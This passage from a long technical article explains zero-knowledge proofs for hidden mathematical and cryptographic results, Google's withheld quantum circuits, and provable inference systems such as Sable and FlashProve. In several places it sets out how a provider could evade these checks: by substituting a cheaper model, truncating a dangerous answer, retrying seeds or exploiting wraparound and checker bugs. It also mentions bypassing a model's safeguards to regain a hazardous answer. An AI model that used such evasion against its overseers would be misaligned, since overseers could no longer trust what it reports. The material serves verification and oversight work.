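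5. The combined proof is compact but not zero-knowledge. SP1 therefore produces one more proof, in a zero-knowledge format called Groth16, that it has a valid combined proof.

The verifier receives the final proof, the key and whatever outputs the checker made public. The secret input never leaves the developer's computer.

### Hiding a mathematical proof

*microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, ran an existing Lean checker inside SP1. The theorem *T* is public, the proof *p* is secret, and the claim is that there is a *p* for which typecheck(*T*, *p*) = true. An earlier Stanford project, zkPi, did this with hand-made circuits that covered only part of Lean's logic. Using the existing checker avoids that limit.

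The students tried it on three very simple theorems. One was that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* for all whole numbers from 0 up. Lean checks the ordinary proof in 2.6 milliseconds. Producing the zero-knowledge version took 957 seconds, or about 16 minutes, mostly for the last stage, which takes about as long for a hard theorem as for an easy one. Checking it took 276 milliseconds, about a hundred times longer than checking the ordinary proof, and the only real benefit was secrecy. The zero-knowledge proofs of the other two theorems took 909 and 1,144 seconds to produce. The students saw no obstacle to larger theorems apart from the slow speed.

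A researcher could use this method to show that someone can break a cipher in fewer steps than its designers intended, without revealing how. The verifier would still have to read the theorem and every definition it depends on. If the prover could hide the definition of "break", the theorem might be true without showing that the cipher is weak.

Some attacks can be checked by running them, without a formal proof. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better way to attack a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, and the company described both openly. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains why the two results have to be checked differently. The HAWK attack runs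 in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so people can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A Lean proof can help there, but it often takes human experts to tell whether the theorem being proved is the right one.

### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, messages and most cryptocurrencies. A private key is a secret number *k*, and the matching public key is the result of adding a fixed point on a curve to itself *k* times. Shortcuts make this quick, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from the public key to *k*. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer do it, but no such machine exists yet.

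Researchers measure the resources this attack needs mainly in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, each made from hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive elementary operations that largely determine the running time. Earlier designs used few of one but many of the other. One needed only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion gates, while another needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits.

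In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, found a way to cut the computing resources needed for the attack by a factor of about ten. Gidney had published similar improvements before, but this time people questioned whether publishing was wise. As a compromise, Google announced on 31 March 2026 that the attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates, but withheld the circuits and published zero-knowledge proofs that it had them. Other researchers had tried such proofs on security flaws that were already public, but Google used them to announce a new result.

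Nobody could run the whole attack, so Babbush and colleagues proved a claim about its most resource-intensive component, a circuit that adds two points on the curve used by Bitcoin and Ethereum. Because ordinary computers cannot simulate most quantum circuits of this size, the team had to make checking practical by building the circuit from a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can simulate for one input at a time.

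The first proof establishes that Google has a circuit, with a published SHA-256 hash, that uses at most:

- 1,175 logical qubits
- 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates
- 17 million operations in total

and that adds points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs. The second proof makes the same claim for a circuit with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

The checker first hashes the secret circuit and publishes the hash. It then feeds the circuit into another hash function, SHAKE256, and uses the output to generate 9,024 unpredictable test inputs. It simulates the circuit on each input, compares the answer with the correct sum, and counts the qubits and gates. If an answer is wrong or a count is over the limit, it stops and there is no proof.

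### Why 9,024 tests were enough

There are about 2^512 possible pairs of points, so the tests covered almost none of them. But if a circuit gives wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 9,024 random tests is at most

0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130.

This again uses the Fiat-Shamir idea. The secret circuit determines the questions, so a cheat who kept changing the circuit and retrying would need around 2^130 attempts to succeed.

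The tests are much less reliable at catching rare errors. A circuit that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes about once in 8,300 attempts, so a cheat who kept trying could get it through. Such errors do not matter for Google's claim, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a few mistakes. Babbush and colleagues note that if 1% of the points are wrong, the algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. Rare errors would matter a great deal for a claim that a safety filter blocks every dangerous request, since an attacker would look for the exceptions.

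Getting from the component to the whole attack takes some arithmetic outside the proof. The attack needs 28 additions, and each also needs table look-ups that cost 3 × 2^16 = 196,608 gates. For the first circuit this gives

(2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28 ≈ 81 million gates,

which is within the announced 90 million. The look-ups add 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191. Anyone who knows the subject can check these steps.

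The figure that got the most attention, that a quantum computer might break a key in about nine minutes, depends on further assumptions. Babbush and colleagues assume that the machine's control system takes 10 microseconds to react and that each gate takes 15 microseconds. Seventy million gates then take about 18 minutes, but the attacker can do half of the work before seeing the public key, which leaves about nine. These assumptions may be reasonable, but the zero-knowledge proof provides no evidence for them.

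### What the claim gave away

Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their statement revealed that the adding circuit uses ordinary reversible logic and that the attack handles the key several bits at a time. They argue that neither fact would surprise an expert, because the recent designs they compare theirs with had done the same.

The published limits were probably more useful to a rival. Trail of Bits compared them with earlier designs and noticed that a common method for the most demanding step, a kind of division, needs 512 extra qubits. To use this method in a circuit as small as Google's, a designer would have to avoid needing those extra qubits. A specialist could therefore see which problem to work on, and that it probably had a solution.

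Google also appears to have published the hash of the circuit file without adding a random string. That seems harmless for a list of up to 17 million operations, which nobody is likely to guess exactly, but a hash like this would not protect a short secret such as the name of a chemical.

### The flawed checker and the rediscovery

In April 2026 Trail of Bits exploited bugs, since patched, in Google's checking program to get a proof of a false claim accepted. The claim was that the circuit needed no Toffoli gates, which Bischoff calls obviously false in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. A less extreme false claim might have fooled people. The bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims, but for about two weeks Google's proof alone gave no good reason to believe them.

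The mistakes were in an ordinary program that Google wrote to run inside the proof system, which itself had worked as intended. Outsiders could find them because Google had published the code. A hidden Lean proof could fail in the same way if the Lean checker had a bug. An overseer should probably refuse any proof whose checker is secret, and give hostile experts time to examine the checker before relying on it.

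On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that need similar resources. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) compares them with Google's. The gate counts in the table are rounded.

| Circuit for adding two points | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
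| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

The zero-knowledge proof did not leak the design. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that Google's researchers had already published the main idea in a paper on a different quantum algorithm that also relies heavily on multiplication. Schrottenloher worked out the rest from the team's earlier papers. Gidney had expected something like this within the year, because circuits for different purposes share parts, so keeping one secret means keeping others secret too.

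The secret had lasted two months. Nobody had a quantum computer that could run the attack, so it is hard to see what harm the delay prevented.

### Should Google have published openly?

Software companies usually deal with this problem through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes the details. Babbush and colleagues argue that this works poorly for elliptic-curve cryptography because there is no quick repair. Every user has to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and that may take years. Meanwhile, the people planning the move need to know how much computing an attack would take, because they may wait too long if they overestimate it.

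Google could have announced the figures without evidence, but Babbush and Neven (2026) point out in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsupported claims can also do damage. The value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence, so a false alarm can work like an attack. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to offer defenders a figure they could trust without giving attackers the design. Google had consulted the US government about this approach, and Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to adopt it.

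Gidney needed little persuading to try the experiment but later decided it was a mistake. One objection is that keeping something secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Google's paper had already prompted a public challenge to design better circuits for adding points.

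Gidney also thinks that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. People who are sure an answer exists don't waste time wondering whether to give up. The mathematician George Dantzig, for example, once solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

The remaining objection is that publishing a zero-knowledge proof could endanger whoever holds the secret. The proof hides the solution but reveals who has it, which exposes them to "rubber-hose cryptanalysis", the cryptographers' term for beating someone until they reveal the key. Gidney considers this an especially good reason not to publish such a proof once working quantum computers exist.

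Gidney concludes that the benefits were negligible and that researchers should publish openly. Ivezic agrees, partly because security planners can now test the open circuits themselves. Secrecy also harms science, because nobody can build on a method they cannot read. According to Bischoff, some experts wondered whether such proofs would become normal as companies with secrets play a larger part in research.

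These are good arguments against what Google did, but they apply mostly to announcing a true result while withholding the method. If Google had announced the same figures without a proof and everyone had believed them, the announcement would have drawn the same attention and put the same people at risk. The proof mattered because it made the claim believable, which helped both defenders and attackers.

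### Which objections apply to an AI's hazardous answer

The objection about attention depends on the audience. Google wanted to warn the whole world, whereas an AI developer may only need to convince one regulator. A private proof attracts no attention unless someone talks about the result. If the developer must make a public announcement, saying that a model has found a serious flaw in some widely used program reveals much less than naming the program.

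Gidney's point about knowing that a solution exists probably matters more for AI. People trying to match someone else's result used to need the skill to do it themselves, but now they can give much of the work to a model. Someone who learns that a model has found an answer also learns that the search is worth doing. An attacker can use the program that checks the developer's answer to test guesses automatically, and a capable model can produce guesses in large numbers. So the answers that best suit a zero-knowledge proof may also be the easiest for others to find once they know that an answer exists.

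Knowing that a weapon can be made helps an attacker less when the weapon is old. States are already known to have made certain nerve agents, and the hard part is making them, so a proof that a model can describe a way to do it would add little. For a new kind of weapon, the fact that it works could be the most dangerous information, but a proof is unlikely to be available because no program can check whether the weapon works.

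An AI developer that holds a secret answer can also be pressured to disclose it, though a leading developer is already an obvious target for anyone who wants to steal its weights. Unlike a review by human inspectors, a proof at least doesn't give the answer to anyone new.

A zero-knowledge proof protects one copy of the answer but does not stop the model from producing another. Even deleting the answer after the proof would help only if the model could not produce it again. Gidney's remark about secrets depending on other secrets seems to apply especially to AI, because anyone who gets past a model's safeguards, steals its weights or builds a similar model may be able to get the same answer.

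How much this matters depends on how long the secret has to last. For a software flaw, two months may be enough. Trail of Bits mentions a common practice of waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing the details. The company that maintains the software needs to see the flaw to fix it, but a developer could use a proof to convince a regulator or worried customers until the patch is out, and then open the commitment. A weapon recipe can't be patched, so keeping it secret for two months would achieve very little.

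### The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret

At the end of November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken a widely used form of encryption. The rumours grew after people noticed a page for a "forthcoming statement" on the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose such discoveries. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's cybersecurity agency said on 30 November it was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a common encryption standard. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

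On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered, separately from the other's, that some of the encryption and signature methods used online were weaker than people had thought. According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government and restricted access to them. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

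The companies published their statement without a zero-knowledge proof or any other evidence that outsiders could check, and they did not name the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings merely weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke the standards completely, and that speculation had grown increasingly dire without an explanation.

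If the companies had been able to break encryption, they could have demonstrated it without special cryptography. A stranger could send them a large number to factor, or a message to sign with someone else's key, and check the result without learning how they did it. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption and only believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. To support that claim, they would need a mathematical proof of how much computing power the attack requires, or a component that others could test, as Google had.

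Either would normally require them to name the algorithm, which they had chosen not to do. A zero-knowledge proof could have avoided this. The public statement might have listed ten standards, and the secret witness could have included both the attack and the name of the standard it affects. Readers would have learned that the discovery was real and that at least one of the ten standards was weaker than it should be, but the proof would also have cast doubt on up to nine sound standards. That might have been acceptable, since the official advice was to move to post-quantum cryptography anyway.

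The companies relied instead on the government's word and their own. A panel such as the review group could offer independent confirmation, and one of its members, Dan Boneh, also worked on Google's quantum paper. But the panel's members would have to read the findings, and according to VandeHei, intelligence officials already feared that China might steal the companies' work.

The name of the affected algorithm soon became public. On 8 December, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic had reportedly known of it since at least October, and OpenAI had replicated the finding in November. The companies call their discoveries separate, so it is unclear whether knowing that a weakness existed helped OpenAI find it.

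If the report is right, it may also affect Groth16, the kind of proof that Google used. Groth16's soundness depends on elliptic curves, and Babbush and colleagues noted the irony that a quantum computer could forge their proof that quantum computers are a threat. A weakness that ordinary computers can exploit might make forgery possible sooner, if it extends to the special curves that Groth16 uses. Nobody has said publicly whether it does. The circuits would stay hidden either way, because Groth16's secrecy does not depend on those curves being hard to break.

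## How can a company prove that a particular model gave a particular answer?

Google's proof did not depend on who or what had designed the circuits, but with an AI developer, where an answer came from can matter as much as its content. A company could serve its customers a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and the replies would still read well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that an outside evaluator also cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the company is serving.

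A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a stated output from a stated input. It is the main product of zkML, the use of zero-knowledge proofs for machine-learning computations. The public statement contains the prompt, the answer and a commitment to the weights. The hidden witness is the weights and the random string that opens the commitment. The relation *R* accepts if the commitment opens to those weights and running the model with them on that prompt gives that answer.

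The developer could in principle run the model inside a virtual machine like SP1. But a model that uses 17 billion weights for each token needs about 34 billion multiplications and additions per token. SP1 would have to cut even one token's work into more than 8,000 pieces and prove each of them. Designers therefore write equations for the model directly, and the process goes like this:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the weights.
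2. It runs the model on the prompt and keeps the intermediate results.
3. It expresses the run as equations that hold only if every step was correct.
4. It proves that its secret numbers satisfy the equations.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

### From floating-point numbers to integers

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded off, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. GPUs, the chips that run these models, add up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on their software and on how many requests they are handling.

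*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a proof system for models of around 30 billion parameters, explains that the equations in a proof must describe a single correct result. However, the same prompt can give slightly different results on different runs, and one changed token changes everything after it.

Designers therefore build a version of the model that uses only integers, which add up to the same total in any order. A weight of 0.37 might be rounded to 24/64 and stored as 24. The company then has to serve this version to its customers, because the proof doesn't cover any other.

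The conversion reduces accuracy somewhat. Solberg compared an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, with the original on a standard collection of text. The two versions gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The practical loss may be smaller, since integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Still, the results of a dangerous-capability test on the original may not hold for the integer version, so it would be safer to test the integer version itself.

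A proof also has to cover how the model picks each token. Most services pick at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give many different replies. The simplest solution is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Sable also allows random choices, but computes them from a seed that depends on a number the client supplies, so that a company can't try seed after seed until it gets a reply it likes.

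### Arithmetic that wraps around

The equations use a finite field, which for a prime number *p* is the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where larger results wrap around, starting again from 0. Sable uses *p* = 2,130,706,433, which is small enough for fast arithmetic on ordinary chips. Random checks are powerful in a field because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few of its points.

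But wrapping round gives a cheat an opening. Suppose the model has to divide 50 by 16 and drop the remainder. The company can prove this by supplying a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* with

50 = 16*q* + *r*.

The correct values are *q* = 3 and *r* = 2. If *p* were 97, the company could falsely claim *q* = 9 and *r* = 3, because 16 × 9 + 3 = 147, which wraps round to 50. The verifier prevents this by also requiring proof that *q* is at most 5 and *r* at most 15. The right-hand side then can't exceed 95, so it never wraps round.

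Values in real models come close to the limit. In Solberg's example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2^29, while Sable's prime is just under 2^31. Sable attaches bounds to every equation to rule out wrapping. Two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, use primes about 77 digits long, so any intermediate value fits, but arithmetic on such large numbers is slower.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

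Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a product without repeating the multiplication. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

and suppose the company claims that their product is

C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The verifier picks a random vector, say *v* = (1, 2), and multiplies it by B and then by A:

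B*v* = (5 × 1 + 6 × 2, 7 × 1 + 8 × 2) = (17, 23)

A(B*v*) = (1 × 17 + 2 × 23, 3 × 17 + 4 × 23) = (63, 143)

It then multiplies the same vector by the claimed product:

C*v* = (19 × 1 + 22 × 2, 43 × 1 + 50 × 2) = (63, 143)

The two sides match. If the company had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145.

The verifier must choose *v* after the company has fixed C. A company that knew *v* in advance could change the top row of C to (21, 21), which also gives 21 + 42 = 63. If the verifier picks the entries of *v* at random from the field, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

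The check saves no work for 2 by 2 matrices. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion to multiply them in the usual way. However, the verifier still needs to see both matrices, and one of them contains the secret weights.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol avoids this by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about a few single values. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised it around 1990 as part of the theory of interactive proofs.

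The company first replaces each matrix with a polynomial that gives the matrix's entries. If we number the rows and columns 0 and 1, then A becomes

A(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y*.

This gives 1 at row 0 and column 0, 2 at row 0 and column 1, and so on. In the same way, B becomes 5 + 2*x* + *y*, and C becomes 19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*. The rule for multiplying matrices then says that

C(*x*, *y*) = A(*x*, 0) × B(0, *y*) + A(*x*, 1) × B(1, *y*),

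and this holds for every *x* and *y* in the field, not just 0 and 1. The protocol runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks *x* = 2 and *y* = 3 at random. The company claims that C(2, 3) = 100.
2. The company sends the polynomial *g*(*k*) = A(2, *k*) × B(*k*, 3), which works out as 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*².
3. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks *k* = 4 at random and computes *g*(4) = 144.
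5. The company states that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

If the company had claimed 101 in step 1, it would have needed a different *g* to pass step 3. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the random *k* would almost certainly have exposed the lie, provided the values in step 5 are correct.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the position in the sum has 12 binary digits. The protocol removes one digit per round, so it takes 12 rounds. The chance of error is at most 24/*p*, or about one in 90 million with Sable's prime. That is too high for a published Fiat-Shamir proof, because a cheater can retry in private. Sable therefore draws these random numbers from an enlarged field with about 2^124 elements, which cuts the chance to around one in 10^36.

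The proof in Sable works backwards through the model. A claim about the last layer's output becomes a claim about that layer's weights and input. The input is the output of the layer before, so the process repeats until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier can see. This leaves a list of claims about the weights, such as B(4, 3) = 16.

### Lookup tables

Some steps in a model are not sums or products. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Low-degree polynomials describe powers of *e* poorly, so designers put them in a table of rounded values. A small table might look like this:

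| Distance below the top score | 256 × *e*^−distance, rounded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 256 |
| 1 | 94 |
| 2 | 35 |

For scores of 7, 6 and 5, the table gives 256, 94 and 35, which total 385. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.4% and 9.1%. Exact arithmetic gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

The company now has to prove that every value it used is in the table. A common method, LogUp, turns this into a comparison of two sums. Suppose a table contains the numbers 0 to 3, and the company looked up 2, 3 and 2. It commits to a count for each row, which here is 0, 0, 2 and 1. The verifier then picks a random *X* and checks that

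1/(*X* − 2) + 1/(*X* − 3) + 1/(*X* − 2) = 2/(*X* − 2) + 1/(*X* − 3).

With *X* = 5, both sides equal 7/6. If the company had used a 7, the left side would contain 1/(*X* − 7), and no set of counts would make the two sides agree at more than a few values of *X*. For a table with two columns, the verifier picks a random multiplier to merge each row into one number. With a multiplier of 1,000, the row (1, 94) becomes 94,001. The sums are far too long for the verifier to add up, so the company proves their totals with sumcheck.

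Wrapping round is a problem here too. In a field of *p* elements, *p* copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so a company could use a false value *p* times without affecting the sum. Large models do enough lookups to make this possible. Solberg reports that a text of 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime. To prevent this, Sable splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, each with its own counts.

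### Opening the weights at a single point

The verifier still has to check claims such as B(4, 3) = 16 without seeing B. A polynomial commitment allows this by letting the company prove the value of a committed polynomial at one chosen point. An ordinary hash of the weights would not work, because the company would have to reveal the whole file to open it.

Hash-based versions treat the secret numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial *f*. The company computes *f* at more points than *f* has coefficients, perhaps twice as many. It then hashes the values, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment. The company can later reveal any one value with the hashes that connect it to the commitment. For a million values, that takes 20 hashes.

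The extra points make cheating easier to detect. Two different polynomials with *n* coefficients agree at fewer than *n* points, so on a list of 2*n* points they differ at more than half of them. A few dozen random checks are then likely to find a difference.

The verifier also needs to know that the committed list came from a polynomial at all. The company shows this by folding the polynomial in half repeatedly. Take *f*(*x*) = 3 + 5*x* + 2*x*² + 4*x*³, and let the verifier send the random number 3. The company multiplies the coefficients of the odd powers by 3 and adds them to those of the even powers:

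(3 + 3 × 5) + (2 + 3 × 4)*y* = 18 + 14*y*, where *y* = *x*².

To check this at *x* = 2, the verifier asks for *f*(2) = 53 and *f*(−2) = −31. Their average, 11, is the contribution of the even powers. Half their difference is 42, and dividing that by *x* gives 21 for the odd powers. The folded polynomial should therefore equal 11 + 3 × 21 = 74 at *y* = 4, which matches 18 + 14 × 4. After enough folds, only one number is left. Alongside the folding, Sable runs a sumcheck that ties this number to the claimed value.

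Each spot check reveals a true value of *f*, which gives the verifier an equation about the secret weights. With enough equations, the verifier could solve for the weights. Sable doesn't mask these values, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Dividing up the work

zkLLM, from 2024, combines these tools to prove the whole model in one go, with its own lookup method and a protocol for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. It handles models of up to 13 billion parameters. zkGPT does the same for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Solberg objects that both approximate functions like softmax without fixing exact integer rules for the model that the company serves. A proof could then be valid under one set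 of rounding rules while customers received text computed under another.

*NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer. Once the company has run the model and fixed the values that pass between layers, different machines can prove the layers in any order. A chain of SHA-256 hashes links the proofs. A model with 12 layers needs 14 proofs, because the steps that turn tokens into numbers and the final numbers into token scores each need one too. The approach makes it easy to add more machines, but every layer needs a valid proof, because a company could substitute anything in an unchecked layer.

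A proof can also rely more heavily on lookups. Jolt, a design for virtual machines, proves that an instruction ran correctly by looking up its result in a table. A full table for adding two 32-bit numbers would have 2^64 rows, but it is so regular that nobody has to write it out. The same method suits the rounding and comparison steps in a neural network, while sumcheck suits the matrix products better.

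### How FlashProve works

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from universities and cryptography companies. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with about 400 billion parameters.

FlashProve is a zkSNARK built from an interactive oracle proof. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover writes out very long lists of numbers and the verifier reads only a few random places in each. Merkle trees keep the prover from changing the lists afterwards, and the Fiat-Shamir step removes the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages back and forth. FlashProve relies on hash functions rather than the elliptic curves that zkLLM and zkGPT use, so neither a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm nor the reported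 weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography should help anyone forge FlashProve's proofs.

According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), three choices make a model of this size manageable. One is to exploit Maverick's mixture-of-experts design, in which layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Each token uses roughly 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and the prover's work grows with the smaller number. A proof for such a model also has to cover the router's choices, or a company could send every token to whichever expert suited it. Solberg tested Sable, which also handles mixture-of-experts models, with a forged proof that used an expert the router had not selected, and the verifier rejected it.

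The prover also runs after the model has finished its reply, so customers can read the reply without waiting for the proof. A model has to write its reply one token at a time, but a GPU can process all the positions in a finished reply at once, just as it does when reading a prompt. FlashProve proves finished requests in batches, typically of 24.

Finally, the prover keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time. Even at four bits each, 400 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on the GPU that Anthropic used. Streaming the weights lets a single GPU produce the proof, but proving still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

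Unlike Sable's commitment, FlashProve's hides the weights, but only for a limited number of proofs. To see how such a limit can arise, suppose a company hides a secret number *s* by picking a random number *t* and revealing only points on the line *s* + *tx*. One point away from *x* = 0 reveals nothing about *s*, but two points reveal it completely. Using more random numbers lets the company safely reveal more points, but there is always a limit. Solberg gives FlashProve's limit as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests each, that is about 16.5 million requests, close to the roughly 16 million that Pogorelec reports. After that, the company would need a new commitment, and an overseer should ask for proof that it contains the same weights.

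### What FlashProve checks about a reply

By default, a FlashProve proof covers the choice of one token. Solberg explains that the prover takes a window of up to 1,024 tokens of text and shows which token the committed model ranks first to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each one to be the model's first choice.

The standard probably has to be somewhat loose if the company generated the reply with its usual software. On two collections of text, the integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. But a looser standard also accepts more replies that the model would not have written.

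Solberg adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for a rival system, describes FlashProve as covering "greedy or fixed-seed decoding". The two accounts don't quite agree, but under either one the proof cannot confirm that a service made its random choices fairly.

FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as valid. This is a nuisance for a customer but could be serious for an overseer, because a developer might show the harmless opening of an answer and leave out the dangerous part. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the rule that decides when the model stops.

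These limits seem fixable, and Anthropic presents the work as intermediate progress. For now, an overseer should ask which setting the company used before treating a FlashProve proof as evidence about a whole conversation.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team wrote the main security guarantees as Lean proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

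The Lean proofs establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, with the weights as the secret.

This kind of checking can catch errors that expert readers miss. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, the company behind SP1, used Claude to translate one of its designs into Lean. The work exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. Succinct had described a protocol as perfectly zero-knowledge, but it was only statistically zero-knowledge, and only against an honest verifier.

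Song says that FlashProve's Lean proofs cover soundness and zero knowledge for single requests, but that nobody has yet formalized zero knowledge for batches. Since FlashProve normally works in batches, the machine-checked guarantee of secrecy does not cover its normal use.

The paper, the protocol written in Lean and the programs that people run may also differ, since Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that all three match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and Anthropic supplies an interactive visualizer to help. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives similar advice. It treats a Lean check as important evidence but recommends running some tests first if an AI wrote the code.

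The programs that check proofs are more mature than the program that makes them. Anthropic released two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but it comes with a Lean proof that it accepts only claims the soundness theorem covers. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use, and it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. That agreement is some evidence against ordinary mistakes, but a cheat would look for an unusual proof on which the two disagree, much as Trail of Bits looked for bugs in Google's checker. For important decisions, an overseer could run the slow verifier.

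The prover has no formal guarantees, which poses a bigger risk to the company than to the overseer. A faulty prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it might leak the weights, for example by reusing its random numbers. The secrecy of the weights therefore depends on the prover, which people still have to audit by traditional means.

### Checking a sample of the ordinary computation

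Song objects to proving an integer version of the model, because companies normally run the ordinary version. The two versions' outputs diverge on long texts and whenever two tokens are nearly tied, so an honest company that serves the ordinary version would sometimes be unable to prove its own reply. The failure could also leak information, because it depends on hidden numbers inside the model.

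FlashProve-Next lets the company keep its usual floating-point software. The company commits to the intermediate results of a reply and proves only a random sample of the steps. For each sampled step, the proof shows that the result is within the rounding error that the company's published rules allow. The errors don't build up, because every check starts from the values that the software used.

If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the errors is at most 2^−105. A cheat who retried 2^64 times would still succeed with a probability of at most 2^−41. Song takes 105 samples in each of three groups, or 315 in total.

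With the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples, and the proving work grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. The check may be good enough to catch a company that saves money by using a cheaper model, because that affects nearly every token. It is poorly suited to hazardous answers, because changing one temperature in a procedure may take a single token.

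Song's system is also much less developed at scale. It has produced proofs for complete replies from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and for replies from a 4-billion-parameter model with only a handful of samples. The table compares the main designs.

| System | What it proves | Arithmetic | Weights stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, zkGPT | The whole model | Integer approximation | Yes |
| NanoZK | Each layer separately | Fixed field arithmetic | Yes |
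| Sable | The whole model and the whole reply | Exact integers | No |
| FlashProve | The whole model; one token by default | Exact integers | Yes, for about 16 million requests |
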